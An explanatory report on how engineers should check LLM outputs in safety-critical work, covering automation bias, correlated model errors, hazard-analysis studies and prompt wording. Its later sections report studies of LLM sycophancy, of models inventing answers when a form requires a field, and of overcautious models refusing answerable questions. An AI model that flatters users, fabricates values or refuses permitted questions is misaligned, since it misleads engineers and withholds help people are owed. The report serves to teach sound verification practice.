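Some errors also take far longer to check for than others. An engineer can compare a quoted pressure with the cited page in a minute. To confirm that a summary has left nothing out, they may have to read the whole archive, which is the work the plant bought the tool to avoid. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an output without proper verification when a task demands more than they have. A reviewer under pressure, with only half an hour, can easily spend it on units, headings and references and sincerely believe they have checked the document.

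Reviewers do sometimes stay alert. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In only 12 observations, a tenth of that number, did a pathologist lose accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction. This may be partly because pathologists can easily check a prediction against the tissue image. An engineer who wonders whether a search has missed a report has nothing comparable to look at. We also can't tell from the trial how the same pathologists would behave after a year of daily use.

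The research reviewed by Yamani and colleagues is mixed on whether high stakes, like those in safety-critical work, keep people alert. In one study, people facing higher risk spent more time verifying the automation's responses and were more accurate. In another, high risk led operators to rely on automation more than on human teammates. A person worried about making a mistake may check more carefully, or may prefer to share the decision with a machine.

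### What people say and what they do

Professionals tend to endorse checking when asked directly. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable using LLM-generated code in a live system without human review, and a smaller group would do so only for non-critical tasks.

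When describing their daily work, however, about half of them said they often or very often turned to an LLM before documentation or colleagues. A clear majority said they frequently relied on one instead of engaging with coworkers or meetings. One participant, asked how a day without the tools would affect their work, said they would wait until the LLM was available again.

These answers don't contradict each other, since a programmer can ask the LLM first and still review every line it writes. But a reviewer needs knowledge from a source other than the LLM. A programmer who learned how a software library works by asking the LLM may end up checking the LLM's code against the LLM's own explanation, and the two will probably agree even if both are wrong. An engineer who learns a design code from a chatbot and then reviews the chatbot's calculation has the same problem.

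The survey cannot measure how carefully anyone reviewed anything, because participants themselves reported both the principle and the habit. De Souza Santos and colleagues recruited most participants through an online panel and do not claim that the sample represents the profession. The 2025 survey on critical thinking by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University also relied on workers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so it calls for the same caution.

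In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Stein reports that pilots in this research programme said beforehand that a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but they did shut it down in the simulator.

Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. A pilot may sincerely recall a second instrument confirming the alert when none did, and a reviewer may misremember in the same way that the cited page supported the draft. An interview or a signature is therefore weak evidence that someone checked. To find out, an organisation has to observe the checking or test it.

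### Does slow document review solve the problem?

A pilot may have seconds to respond to an alert, while a team reviewing a reactor's safety analysis may have months. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, argues that the extra time helps in some ways and creates new problems in others.

One common reason for trusting a machine is having no time to do anything else, and extra time removes it. A nuclear review also passes through the first analyst, the technical staff and their managers, among others, and each of them could catch an error that the others missed. Regulators must also write down the reasons for their decisions, which forces someone to engage with the evidence and leaves a record that others can challenge. Stein adds that this written explanation is a safeguard only if the reasoning is the reviewer's own. A reviewer who pastes in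 the tool's reasoning can meet the requirement without engaging with the evidence, which defeats most of the review's purpose.

Reviewers become used to a reliable tool over months or years, a process called habituation, so there is no clear point at which they stop checking. Because the documents are long and dense, reviewers are also strongly tempted to rely on the tool to check for completeness. Staff who no longer do routine reviews by hand may gradually lose the skill to recognise a bad one.

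When several people share responsibility for a check, it can go undone. The analyst assumes that the technical reviewer will open the references, and the technical reviewer assumes that the analyst already has. The manager sees two signatures, though neither person has opened the references. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

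Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if they work independently, but close to 10% if the second skims because the first has already signed. People who feel personally accountable seem to check more, though a signature line alone may not create that feeling.

Stein gives a military example of oversight that existed mainly on paper. During the Iraq war in 2003, operators of US Patriot missile systems fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in two separate incidents after the automation wrongly classified the aircraft as threats. Three people died. A later analysis found unwarranted trust in the system's classifications and traced it to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. The training had put too little emphasis on verifying threats independently. The setting is much faster than document review and the comparison is loose,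 but the incidents show that an organisation can teach people to trust a system too much.

Stein's account of slow review is plausible, but it is largely a prediction. He acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because few regulators use AI at scale, and he describes his contribution as "anticipatory". His evidence on time pressure comes from experiments on risky choices, which are only distantly related to reading a safety analysis. For habituation, he relies on general reviews of automation research, and most of that research comes from time-critical work. He cites no study that followed document reviewers over a long period and measured what they caught.

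He argues that an organisation should ask "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" as well as how often the tool is wrong. This practical question does not depend on the missing evidence.

### How a more accurate tool can leave more errors

An escaped error is an error in an AI output that passes review and enters the engineering record. Two quantities determine how common these errors are:

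escaped-error rate = tool's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a tool gets 5% of its statements wrong and reviewers miss 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of all statements are errors that reach the record. If a new, better tool gets only 1% wrong, but reviewers relax and miss 80% of the errors, that share rises to 0.8%, even though the new tool makes one-fifth as many errors.

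Part of the jump from 10% to 80% could occur without any complacency, because better tools may eliminate the obvious errors first, leaving the subtle ones. In the Idaho National Laboratory draft, the leftover AI conversations were obvious errors and the false leak rate was a subtle one. The table illustrates this effect with invented numbers for 1,000 statements.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share missed | Escaped errors |
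|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, careful reviewer | 40, all caught | 10, of which 5 caught | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Better tool, equally careful reviewer | None | 10, of which 5 caught | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Better tool, less careful reviewer | None | 10, of which 2 caught | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 (0.8%) |

In the second row, the tool has improved greatly but the record has not, because the reviewer was already catching every error the supplier fixed. In the third row, the reviewer has grown used to clean drafts and catches two subtle errors instead of five, a modest decline that is enough to make the record worse.

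A better tool does not always lead to more errors escaping review. If reviewers had missed 30% of the older tool's errors, 1.5% of its statements would have been escaped errors. Fewer errors would then escape with the better tool even if nobody reviewed its work, because only 1% of its statements are wrong. More errors can escape only when the new tool's error rate is higher than the old rate of escaped errors. The risk is therefore greatest for organisations whose reviewers were catching nearly everything.

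Nobody has published figures for safety-critical engineering on how the share of a tool's errors that engineers miss changes as they move to better tools. Experiments suggest that this share varies widely with the task. Skitka's students followed about 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, while the lung pathologists were misled by about 10% of the model's wrong predictions. The comparison is rough because the two studies define a miss differently, but a rise of that size in the share of errors missed could easily outweigh a new model's gain in accuracy.

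The formula also counts every error equally, although a misspelt name and a false containment limit have very different consequences. It gives only the rate of escaped errors, so if a plant responds to a better tool by producing three times as many documents, the total can rise while the rate falls.

Most organisations can easily count the errors that their reviewers catch. In the table, that count falls from 45 to five when the tool improves, and to two when the reviewer also becomes less careful. A manager who sees only this count could take either figure as a sign of improvement.

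## How should an engineer check what the tool produces?

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error by choosing a check that cannot find it. Repeating a calculation, for example, will not reveal that one of its inputs belongs to another pump. For each kind of output, the table gives the typical error, a check that can find it, and a common check that usually misses it.

| Output | Typical error | Check that finds it | Check that misses it |
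|---|---|---|---|
| Citation or quoted requirement | A real document, but the wrong revision, clause or equipment | Open the controlled copy and read the clause with its scope and exceptions | Confirming that the document exists |
| Number | Right unit, wrong value | Trace the figure to the drawing, data sheet or inspection record that establishes it | Asking whether it looks reasonable |
| Calculation | An assumption that nobody stated | List every input and find the source of each | Repeating the arithmetic with the same inputs |
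| Code or CAD (computer-aided design) model | It runs, but does something other than what the job requires | Tests that someone wrote from the requirement without relying on the code | Running it once, or using tests that the same tool wrote |
| Summary | An important record left out | Search or sample the original records without using the summary | Comparing each sentence with its citation |
| List of hazards | A missing hazard | Compare it with a list that people who know the plant made separately | Reviewing the listed hazards one by one |

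The table is based on engineering practice and on how each error arises, not on experiments that compare one check with another.

### Citations and numbers

A fabricated reference is fairly easy to catch because the reviewer won't be able to find the document. A reference to a real document takes more care to check, since the quoted clause may come from a superseded revision, apply to a different class of equipment, or have an exception two paragraphs later. The draft may also change "shall" to "should", which makes a requirement sound like advice. The reviewer should therefore open the document from the organisation's own controlled register, not from the tool's link, and read around the quoted passage.

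The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment looked at the sources, but many were still led to a wrong answer by a source that seemed to fit. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking that the page gives the figure for the component and conditions they are working with, and not just that the figure appears there.

An order-of-magnitude check takes seconds and will often catch a slipped decimal point. It would not have caught the wrong containment leak rate in the Idaho National Laboratory draft, which gave 10,500 instead of 5,500. The engineer has to trace such a figure to the record that establishes it. A later report that quotes the same figure is weaker evidence, since its author may have copied the error. As more reports start as AI drafts, an engineer may also find two documents that agree only because the same tool produced both.

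### Qualify, validate, verify

Some nuclear human-performance training teaches a short routine for judging information, called "qualify, validate, verify". In its usual form, a person asks whether the source is qualified to give the information, whether the information fits what they already know, and whether an independent source confirms it. Software engineers use "validate" and "verify" in other senses, so a team that adopts the routine should write down what it means by each term.

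*HPI for Knowledge Workers* (Petrowski, Ramsey and colleagues, 2022) collects similar tools for people at US Department of Energy sites whose work is mainly thinking and writing. It includes a pocket guide for engineers, based on INPO's methods. One routine in the guide tells engineers to confirm what they know and do not know, including the source and validity of critical facts. They should then test the situation against facility documents or standards, and ask another qualified person to check the information. The guide also warns against "believing the source of information is absolutely reliable".

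Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool how often a certain relief valve needs testing. The tool answers "every 24 months" and cites a plant procedure.

To qualify the source, the engineer has to check the document behind the tool's answer. A language model is not a qualified source for a fact about one valve, but the procedure it retrieved may be. The engineer needs to know which documents the tool could search and which revision it retrieved. If the tool cannot show a document, its answer is only a lead to follow up.

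Engineers should also consider their own qualifications. The pocket guide estimates a chance of error between one in two and one in ten when someone faces a problem with no familiar rule or pattern, and it advises involving another person. An engineer who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar field faces this kind of problem and is also poorly equipped to notice a bad answer.

To validate an answer, the engineer compares it with experience. If similar valves at the plant have a 12-month interval, an answer of 24 months needs an explanation. But an answer that fits experience may still be wrong, since an LLM's errors tend to be plausible. Many reviewers probably stop at this step because it feels like a check and takes little time.

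To verify the answer, the engineer opens the current procedure and compares the interval with the valve's test history. They might also ask the engineer who looks after that system, preferably without mentioning the tool's figure. Asking the tool whether it is sure does not verify the answer.

Evidence that routines like this work is limited. An author at TapRooT, a company that investigates the causes of accidents, lists 17 human-performance tools, including the questioning attitude and independent verification. Some have been used for almost 20 years, but the author has never seen comprehensive research showing that they are effective. A literature review found supporting research for some of them.

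### A worked example: the wall of a pressure vessel

Suppose an engineer asks an AI tool for the minimum wall thickness of a cylindrical steel pressure vessel. A standard formula from the American pressure-vessel code is:

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

Here P is the design pressure (2 MPa), R is the inside radius (750 mm) and S is the stress that the code allows in the steel (138 MPa). E is the weld efficiency, which reduces the strength that the designer may count on at a welded seam. It depends on the type of joint and on how thoroughly inspectors will X-ray it. In this example, the weld inspection specification calls for X-rays of selected spots only, which gives E = 0.85:

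t = (2 × 750) / (138 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 2) = 1500 / 116.1 = 12.9 mm

The tool silently assumes E = 1.0, the value for a fully X-rayed seam:

t = (2 × 750) / (138 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 2) = 1500 / 136.8 = 11.0 mm

A buyer might then order 12 mm plate, believing it was a millimetre thicker than necessary, when it would be almost a millimetre too thin. With the correct weld efficiency, an 11.0 mm wall is allowed to carry only about 1.7 MPa, 15% below the design pressure. These figures exclude the extra thickness that a real design adds for corrosion.

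Most of the obvious checks approve the wrong answer:

| Check | Result for 11.0 mm |
|---|---|
| Units | Pass. The pressures cancel and leave millimetres |
| Order of magnitude | Pass. About a centimetre is sensible for a vessel of this size |
| Rough hand estimate, t ≈ PR/S | Pass. It gives 10.9 mm, within 1% of the tool's answer |
| A colleague repeats the calculation with the tool's inputs | Pass. The arithmetic is correct |
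| Trace every input to its source | Fail. The weld inspection specification supports 0.85, not 1.0 |

The hand estimate is misleading here because it leaves out weld efficiency, as the tool in effect did. It therefore supports the wrong answer and makes the correct one look almost 20% too high. The finished vessel would probably also pass its pressure test, because the code keeps the allowable stress well below the steel's yield stress.

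To find the error, the engineer should take the formula from the code and list each symbol with its value and the document that supports it. The tool's output may omit E, since multiplying by 1.0 changes nothing. The code's formula includes E, so the engineer has to list it and find a source for its value.

Petrowski and colleagues' pocket guide has a routine for assumptions that fits this case. The engineer writes down the assumption, what it affects and the worst outcome if it is wrong. The engineer also looks for objective evidence, inspects the equipment where possible, and settles every open assumption before the work goes to the customer. For a new vessel, the evidence is the weld inspection specification. For an existing one, the engineer should also confirm that the inspectors took the X-rays. The record is also useful later if a fabricator asks to X-ray less of the seam, because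 that would change E.

The collection by Petrowski and colleagues notes that phrases such as "I think" or "we've always done it this way" often reveal an assumption. An AI draft can contain the same assumption without any such phrase to reveal it.

People make such errors without AI too. At one site, engineers miscalculated how long a tank would take to reach an explosive limit because they ignored its irregular shape. Trainers now use an exercise in which engineers measure the volume of the edible part of a banana, where the typical mistake is forgetting to exclude the skin.

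The collection also describes dividing a review between two people. The first checks the mathematics, while the second examines its purpose, method and assumptions and asks what is missing. In the vessel example, the first reviewer would approve 11.0 mm. The second has reason to ask about the weld, but will do so only if they know about weld efficiency. Petrowski and colleagues warn that if a reviewer has the same knowledge as the author, an organisation risks missing what neither knows.

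### Code and CAD models

Software can check code and CAD models better than it can check prose. A deterministic check gives the same verdict whenever it is run on the same input. A compiler will reject a faulty line of code however many good files came before it, which avoids the complacency that can affect a human reviewer. An engineer still has to decide what the check should test.

Suppose an LLM writes a script that estimates the remaining life of pipes from thickness readings. The script gives correct answers for three pipes, but it treats a blank reading as no corrosion, so a pipe that nobody measured appears to be in perfect condition. A test with complete data will never reveal this. Someone has to think of testing a blank reading, and they are more likely to do so if they work from the inspection records and the requirement instead of from the script.

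Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the checking software correctly tests the rules it was given, and whether those rules capture what the engineer needs. Without a rule about access, a program can confirm that a bracket has four 10 mm holes in the right places and approve it even though no wrench can reach its bolts.

Tan tried this approach on the structural analysis of a segment of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. He divided the work into 17 units and fixed the acceptance criteria and tools before the run. An LLM wrote the program that generated the CAD model, which passed all 23 deterministic checks on the first attempt. Established engineering software performed the stress analysis.

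The calculated stresses were favourable, but some still did not pass. Stress-analysis software divides a part into a mesh of small elements, and engineers normally repeat the calculation with a finer mesh until the answer stops changing. Tan had set a rule beforehand requiring evidence that this had happened. Where the evidence was insufficient, the workflow referred the result to an engineer for judgement. Without that rule, a reviewer could easily have accepted the result because the stress was favourable.

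Tan's case shows a more demanding test than checking whether the output runs. According to Tan, earlier researchers who had an LLM write scripts for the design program FreeCAD judged the scripts mainly by whether they ran. The case involves one author and one component, and Tan does not claim that it proves the structure safe or the method faster.

### Finding what a summary leaves out

To find omissions, the reviewer needs something from outside the summary to compare it with.

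The easiest first check is often to compare the tool's output with an existing list. If the plant's register contains 64 welds and the summary covers 61, the reviewer knows that three are missing and can find out which. This works for components, required tests, the headings of a licence application and anything else that someone has already counted. It does not help with an unexpected event that is not on any list.

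An engineer can also test the tool by asking experienced staff to name a few relevant events before running the search, then checking whether the tool finds them. A miss is a clear warning, and the reason for it, perhaps an old name for a component, may help the engineer find other missing reports. Finding them all is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because people tend to remember the dramatic events that are easiest to search for.

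The engineer can also read a random sample of the records that the tool did not select. Tan mentions a standard statistical rule for choosing the sample size. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

Suppose a tool selects 40 reports from an archive of 2,000 as relevant. An engineer reads 60 of the other 1,960 at random and finds nothing relevant. Up to about 5% of the 1,960, or 98 reports, could still be relevant. To lower that limit to 1%, the engineer would need to read about 300 and still find nothing relevant.

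A small random sample will therefore usually show when a tool misses many records, but it will probably not include the one report that matters. If a single omission could be dangerous, the engineer should also search where the tool is most likely to fail, such as in scanned handwriting or reports from before a component was renamed. If the archive is small and the consequences are serious, it may be best to read everything.

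Comparing two separate searches can help an engineer estimate how many relevant reports both missed. Suppose the AI tool finds 40 relevant reports and the engineer's keyword search finds 30, with 24 in both. The keyword search found 24 of the AI tool's 40 reports, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant reports, there are about 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two searches found 46 different reports between them, so about four are probably still missing.

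This estimate assumes that the two searches miss reports independently. If both fail on the same badly scanned pages, their results will overlap more, and the estimate of missed reports will be too low.

### How do LLM hazard lists compare with engineers' work?

A hazard list has the same problem as a summary, but nobody has a complete archive of possible accidents to compare it with. Researchers usually compare an LLM's list with one made by experts.

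Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, used structured case studies of early-stage design to compare LLM-generated hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Seldon judged the work on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. The abstract concludes, in general terms, that LLMs show promise for improving documentation, traceability and knowledge transfer, but as an aid to experts and not a replacement for them.

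The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS reached a similar view with a tool that uses retrieval. The tool first turns a short description of a system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, and people review the fuller description before the tool proposes hazards. The researchers tested it on a limited example of people and machines working together in manufacturing. Its list of hazards was better and more clearly structured than an ordinary LLM's and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but it was less complete than a list made by experts alone.

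That result supports using the tool to prepare for a workshop, but it is a poor reason to cancel the workshop. Halving the effort may not be worth missing a hazard that the workshop would have found, and a single small example cannot show how often the tool would miss such a hazard.

Diemert and Weber report that 64% of an LLM's hazard-analysis responses contained useful information. An engineer would have to recognise and discard the rest. The figure also does not count hazards the LLM missed.

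More recent work tries to make the analysis complete by design. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding potential causes of accidents in the way a system is controlled. The analyst starts with losses to avoid, such as a death, and identifies the hazards that could lead to them. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe, for example if it comes too late, and write a constraint to prevent that.

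In this tool, ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The LLM then fills in the slots, so it cannot skip one unnoticed. When the tool analysed itself using Claude Opus 4.8, it identified 13 losses and 15 hazards and filled 156 slots. It linked every slot to at least one hazard and every hazard to at least one slot. Of the 156 constraints, 118 cited a verified reference, and the other 38 had no citation rather than a made-up one.

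These figures show that the analysis covers everything on its own lists, but not whether there should have been a sixteenth hazard or whether someone left a controller out of the system description. A reviewer might also ask why the tool marked none of the 156 slots as not applicable. Perhaps every slot needed a constraint, but a tool that never rules anything out can make serious items hard to find among trivial ones.

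*Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared models from five suppliers on three hardware systems and found that their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. An engineer who has seen only one model's list cannot tell from it whether that model was one of the more thorough ones.

Graydon and Lehman distinguish studies that only compare LLMs or prompting techniques with each other from studies that compare LLM output with human work. The first kind can help a buyer choose a tool, but even the best tool tested may not be good enough for the job. When a study compares an LLM's output with a list of hazards written by experts, the experts may have missed some, and an LLM that finds one of those may score lower for disagreeing with them.

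A review team can therefore get the most from an AI list by making its own list separately and then discussing the differences. A hazard that only the AI listed may be a useful addition or may belong to another kind of plant. Hazards that the team listed but the tool missed may suggest where to look for other omissions. Research on anchoring suggests that people who read the tool's output first are likely to produce a less independent list.

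### Can a second model do the checking?

Human checking is slow, so many people ask the same model to review its answer, or give the answer to another company's model. This can catch errors, but the checker will miss an error if it makes the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens across more than 350 models. They used two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a set of ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions. None of this was engineering work. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

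| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Two closely related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. A model that checks its own work is presumably even more likely to repeat its errors.

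Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the brand names whether two models are independent.

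The chance figures probably make the correlation look somewhat more alarming than it is, because they are calculated as if every wrong option were equally tempting. Some wrong answers attract almost every model and person, so two models can share a mistake because the question is misleading as well as because they learned from similar text. The cause makes little difference to an engineer who wants an independent check.

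A second model that answers the same question will miss an error only if it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer:

share of errors missed = share that the second model also gets wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer

Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the two then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues measured on HELM, the second model would miss 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the first model's errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second model might be wrong on only 10% of those questions and choose the same wrong answer a third of the time, so it would miss about 3%. The 50% and 10% are invented, but the example shows how much a calculation that assumes independence can underestimate the missed errors.

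The example also shows why a second model can be useful. Its output would differ from the first model's on 70% of the errors, and each difference would give an engineer a reason to check.

Taking a vote among several models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this on legal questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Part of that gap may come from weaker models outvoting better ones. The comparison also favors the single model a little, because an engineer would not know in advance which model was best.

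For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but the vote could not pick it out. An engineer with the source document often can, so a dissenting answer deserves attention even when the other 14 models agree on a different one.

Models can also all agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that, out of more than 12,000 questions, all 37 models tested answered 160 incorrectly. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of ten options, and on six others, 36 did. These are older models, and some of the questions may have had a faulty answer key, but the result is still a reason not to treat a unanimous answer as proof.

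Real engineering questions are seldom multiple choice. If two models each produce a made-up design pressure for an obscure pipe, the values may well differ, and the difference will show that neither can be trusted. The models are more likely to agree on a wrong value that is common in textbooks, such as a weld efficiency of 1.0, or on one that both took from the same outdated document. A second model may therefore be better at catching random fabrications than at catching conventional assumptions, though the multiple-choice studies did not test this.

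Kim and colleagues also studied how models judge each other's answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underestimated better models, because it marked correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. An organisation that uses an older, cheaper model to check a newer one should expect some correct answers to be flagged as errors.

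A second model is more useful if the engineer gives it the original documents without the first model's answer and asks it to do the task again, because a model that sees a finished draft may follow it. For hazards and summaries, the second model can also look for what is missing. The engineer should then settle each difference by checking the source rather than asking a third model.

If the second model finds nothing wrong, the engineer still has to trace the important figures and assumptions. How reliable its approval is depends on the two models and the task. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this for each pair of models against answers known to be correct. An engineering team could do this with old drafts whose errors it has already found.

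## What can prompt design do, and what can it not do?

A prompt is everything an engineer types or attaches when making a request. A good prompt makes some errors less likely and others easier to find, but it does not guarantee a correct answer, so the engineer must still check the answer against its sources.

### The same question, asked badly and well

Suppose a plant wants to run a hot-water line at 15 bar and 180 °C. An engineer needs to know whether its Class 150 flanges, the bolted rings that join the pipes, are strong enough. A hurried engineer might type:

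> We think the Class 150 flanges on the hot-water line are fine at 15 bar and 180 °C, right?

A better request takes a few minutes longer to write:

> The attached file is our controlled copy of the flange standard, 2020 edition. What maximum gauge pressure, in bar, does it allow for a Class 150 flange in A105 carbon steel at 180 °C? Quote the table entries you use, with table and page numbers, and show any interpolation. List the assumptions that affect the figure, and anything in the standard that could lower it. If the standard does not give the answer, write "not found" and list the sections you searched.

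Suppose the standard allows 15.8 bar at 150 °C and 13.8 bar at 200 °C. Interpolation gives a limit of about 14.6 bar at 180 °C, which is below 15 bar, so the flanges are inadequate. The better request leaves out the 15 bar figure, and the engineer compares it with the limit afterwards.

| Change to the request | Error it targets |
|---|---|
| Leave out "we think", "right?" and the hoped-for 15 bar | The model agrees with the engineer |
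| Attach the controlled copy and name its edition | A figure from training text or a superseded edition |
| State the material, temperature and units | A correct figure for another steel, or a mix-up between gauge and absolute pressure |
| Ask for table entries and page numbers | A figure that nobody can trace |
| Ask for assumptions and contrary evidence | A hidden choice, or an exception in a footnote |
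| Allow "not found" | A fabricated answer |
| Ask only for the limit, and compare it separately | A wrong step inside a reasonable-looking verdict |

Even a perfect answer to this request could be wrong for the line, because someone may have fitted a different flange years ago, or a valve on the same line may have a lower limit. The standard doesn't contain this information, so no wording of the prompt will retrieve it.

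What to add to a prompt depends on the question. For a diagnosis, the engineer can ask the model which other faults would produce the same symptoms, and which measurement would tell them apart. That gives the engineer something to test on the plant, even if the model's main explanation is wrong.

### When the model agrees with the engineer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view the user has expressed or implied. It is a particular problem in review work, because an engineer who asks for a second opinion may get a better-worded version of their own.

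In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) studied how a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships and health, then turned each into statements that made the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to both versions, and two AI graders scored the responses for sycophancy. Questions produced almost none, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores also rose as the user sounded more certain.

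Asking a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. An engineer can get the same benefit by writing a question instead of a statement.

Debatable questions have no right answer, so this experiment cannot show how often sycophancy makes a model wrong. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models with published weights on about 42,000 factual questions, adding correct and incorrect suggestions in 21 wordings. The most harmful wording presented a wrong answer as a shared belief ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?") and cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have treated this wording as a scenario to continue instead of a question to answer.

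On science and technology questions, the models abandoned about 15% of their correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one. Larger models were less swayed by wrong suggestions. Saying that the answer was for a very important project, rather than for curiosity, changed accuracy by at most four points. Adding "this is safety-critical" to a leading question will therefore probably do little.

Newer models resist some leading prompts but not others. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Ending the question with "right?" instead of asking it neutrally made GPT-3.5 Turbo agree 4 points more often and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less often. But when the user first said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked a neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

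Sounding unsure doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy either. Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy when users expressed less certainty, but Parikh found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. The safest course is to leave the preferred answer out of the question. None of these experiments used engineering questions, so their percentages won't carry over directly, but an engineer loses nothing by wording a question neutrally.

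Sometimes the engineer can't avoid stating a view, for example when asking for comments on a finished calculation. Attaching an authoritative document may help. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user's belief, models more often sided with the source. They would presumably side with a superseded standard too, so the engineer should check that a standard is current before attaching it.

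### Asking for criticism in a fresh session

In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it uses to write the next one. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that, on neutral evidence, a Gemma model was 31.9 percentage points less likely to decline to answer when the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant. For another model, gpt-oss, the drop was 6.7 points.

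The experiment supports asking for criticism in a new session only indirectly, because it measured whether models would decline, not how well they criticize. But it suggests that a model is more likely to keep supporting a claim once the claim is in the conversation. In the new session, the engineer can provide the draft and its source documents without the earlier discussion, and ask for the strongest reasons to reject the draft.

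Describing the draft as another AI's work may also help. Seo and colleagues found that models gave less weight to wrong answers credited to ChatGPT than to those credited to a human expert. However, a fresh session does not make the critic independent, since the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Permission to answer "not found"

An engineer who asks "What is the test interval for this valve?" implies that an interval exists. Asking first whether the procedure gives one removes that implication. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested a similar change in wording with made-up terms. Models fabricated an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the term meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

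Explicitly permitting a model to abstain also helps. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test on older models in which an instruction to abstain was enough to reduce hallucination to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that models declined more unsolvable mathematical problems, and few solvable ones, when given a hint that a problem might be unsolvable.

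The format of the answer can undo this benefit. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models a social-media post that showed a count of 870 replies but none of their text, and asked what people thought. The only honest answer was that the replies were missing. Each model answered in prose, then in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, and then in a form with required fields and no such option.

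| Model | Invented an answer in prose | In a form with an "insufficient evidence" option | In a form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused to fill it in) |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Many company tools put a model's output straight into a database or template. If "design pressure" is a required field, a model may supply a value even when the drawing gives none and the same model would have reported the omission in conversation. Telling the model not to guess may not help. In a smaller test by Usman, an instruction not to infer an opinion did not change the results with the required form for four of six models.

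The "insufficient evidence" option stopped GPT-5.5 from making up answers but had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet never invented a customer's words, though, in a similar test with untranscribed phone calls. These results come from one independent researcher's small samples, and the tasks were very different from engineering work. The results are still a good reason for an organisation to test its own form with documents that lack the answer.

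Too much caution also makes a model less useful. On general-knowledge questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half the time. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search tools that refuse when their index seems unable to support an answer. These tools gave fewer confident wrong answers, but they also wrongly refused 1% to 23% of answerable questions, depending on the model and the setting. With a stricter method that used an LLM as the judge, the range was 16% to 58%.

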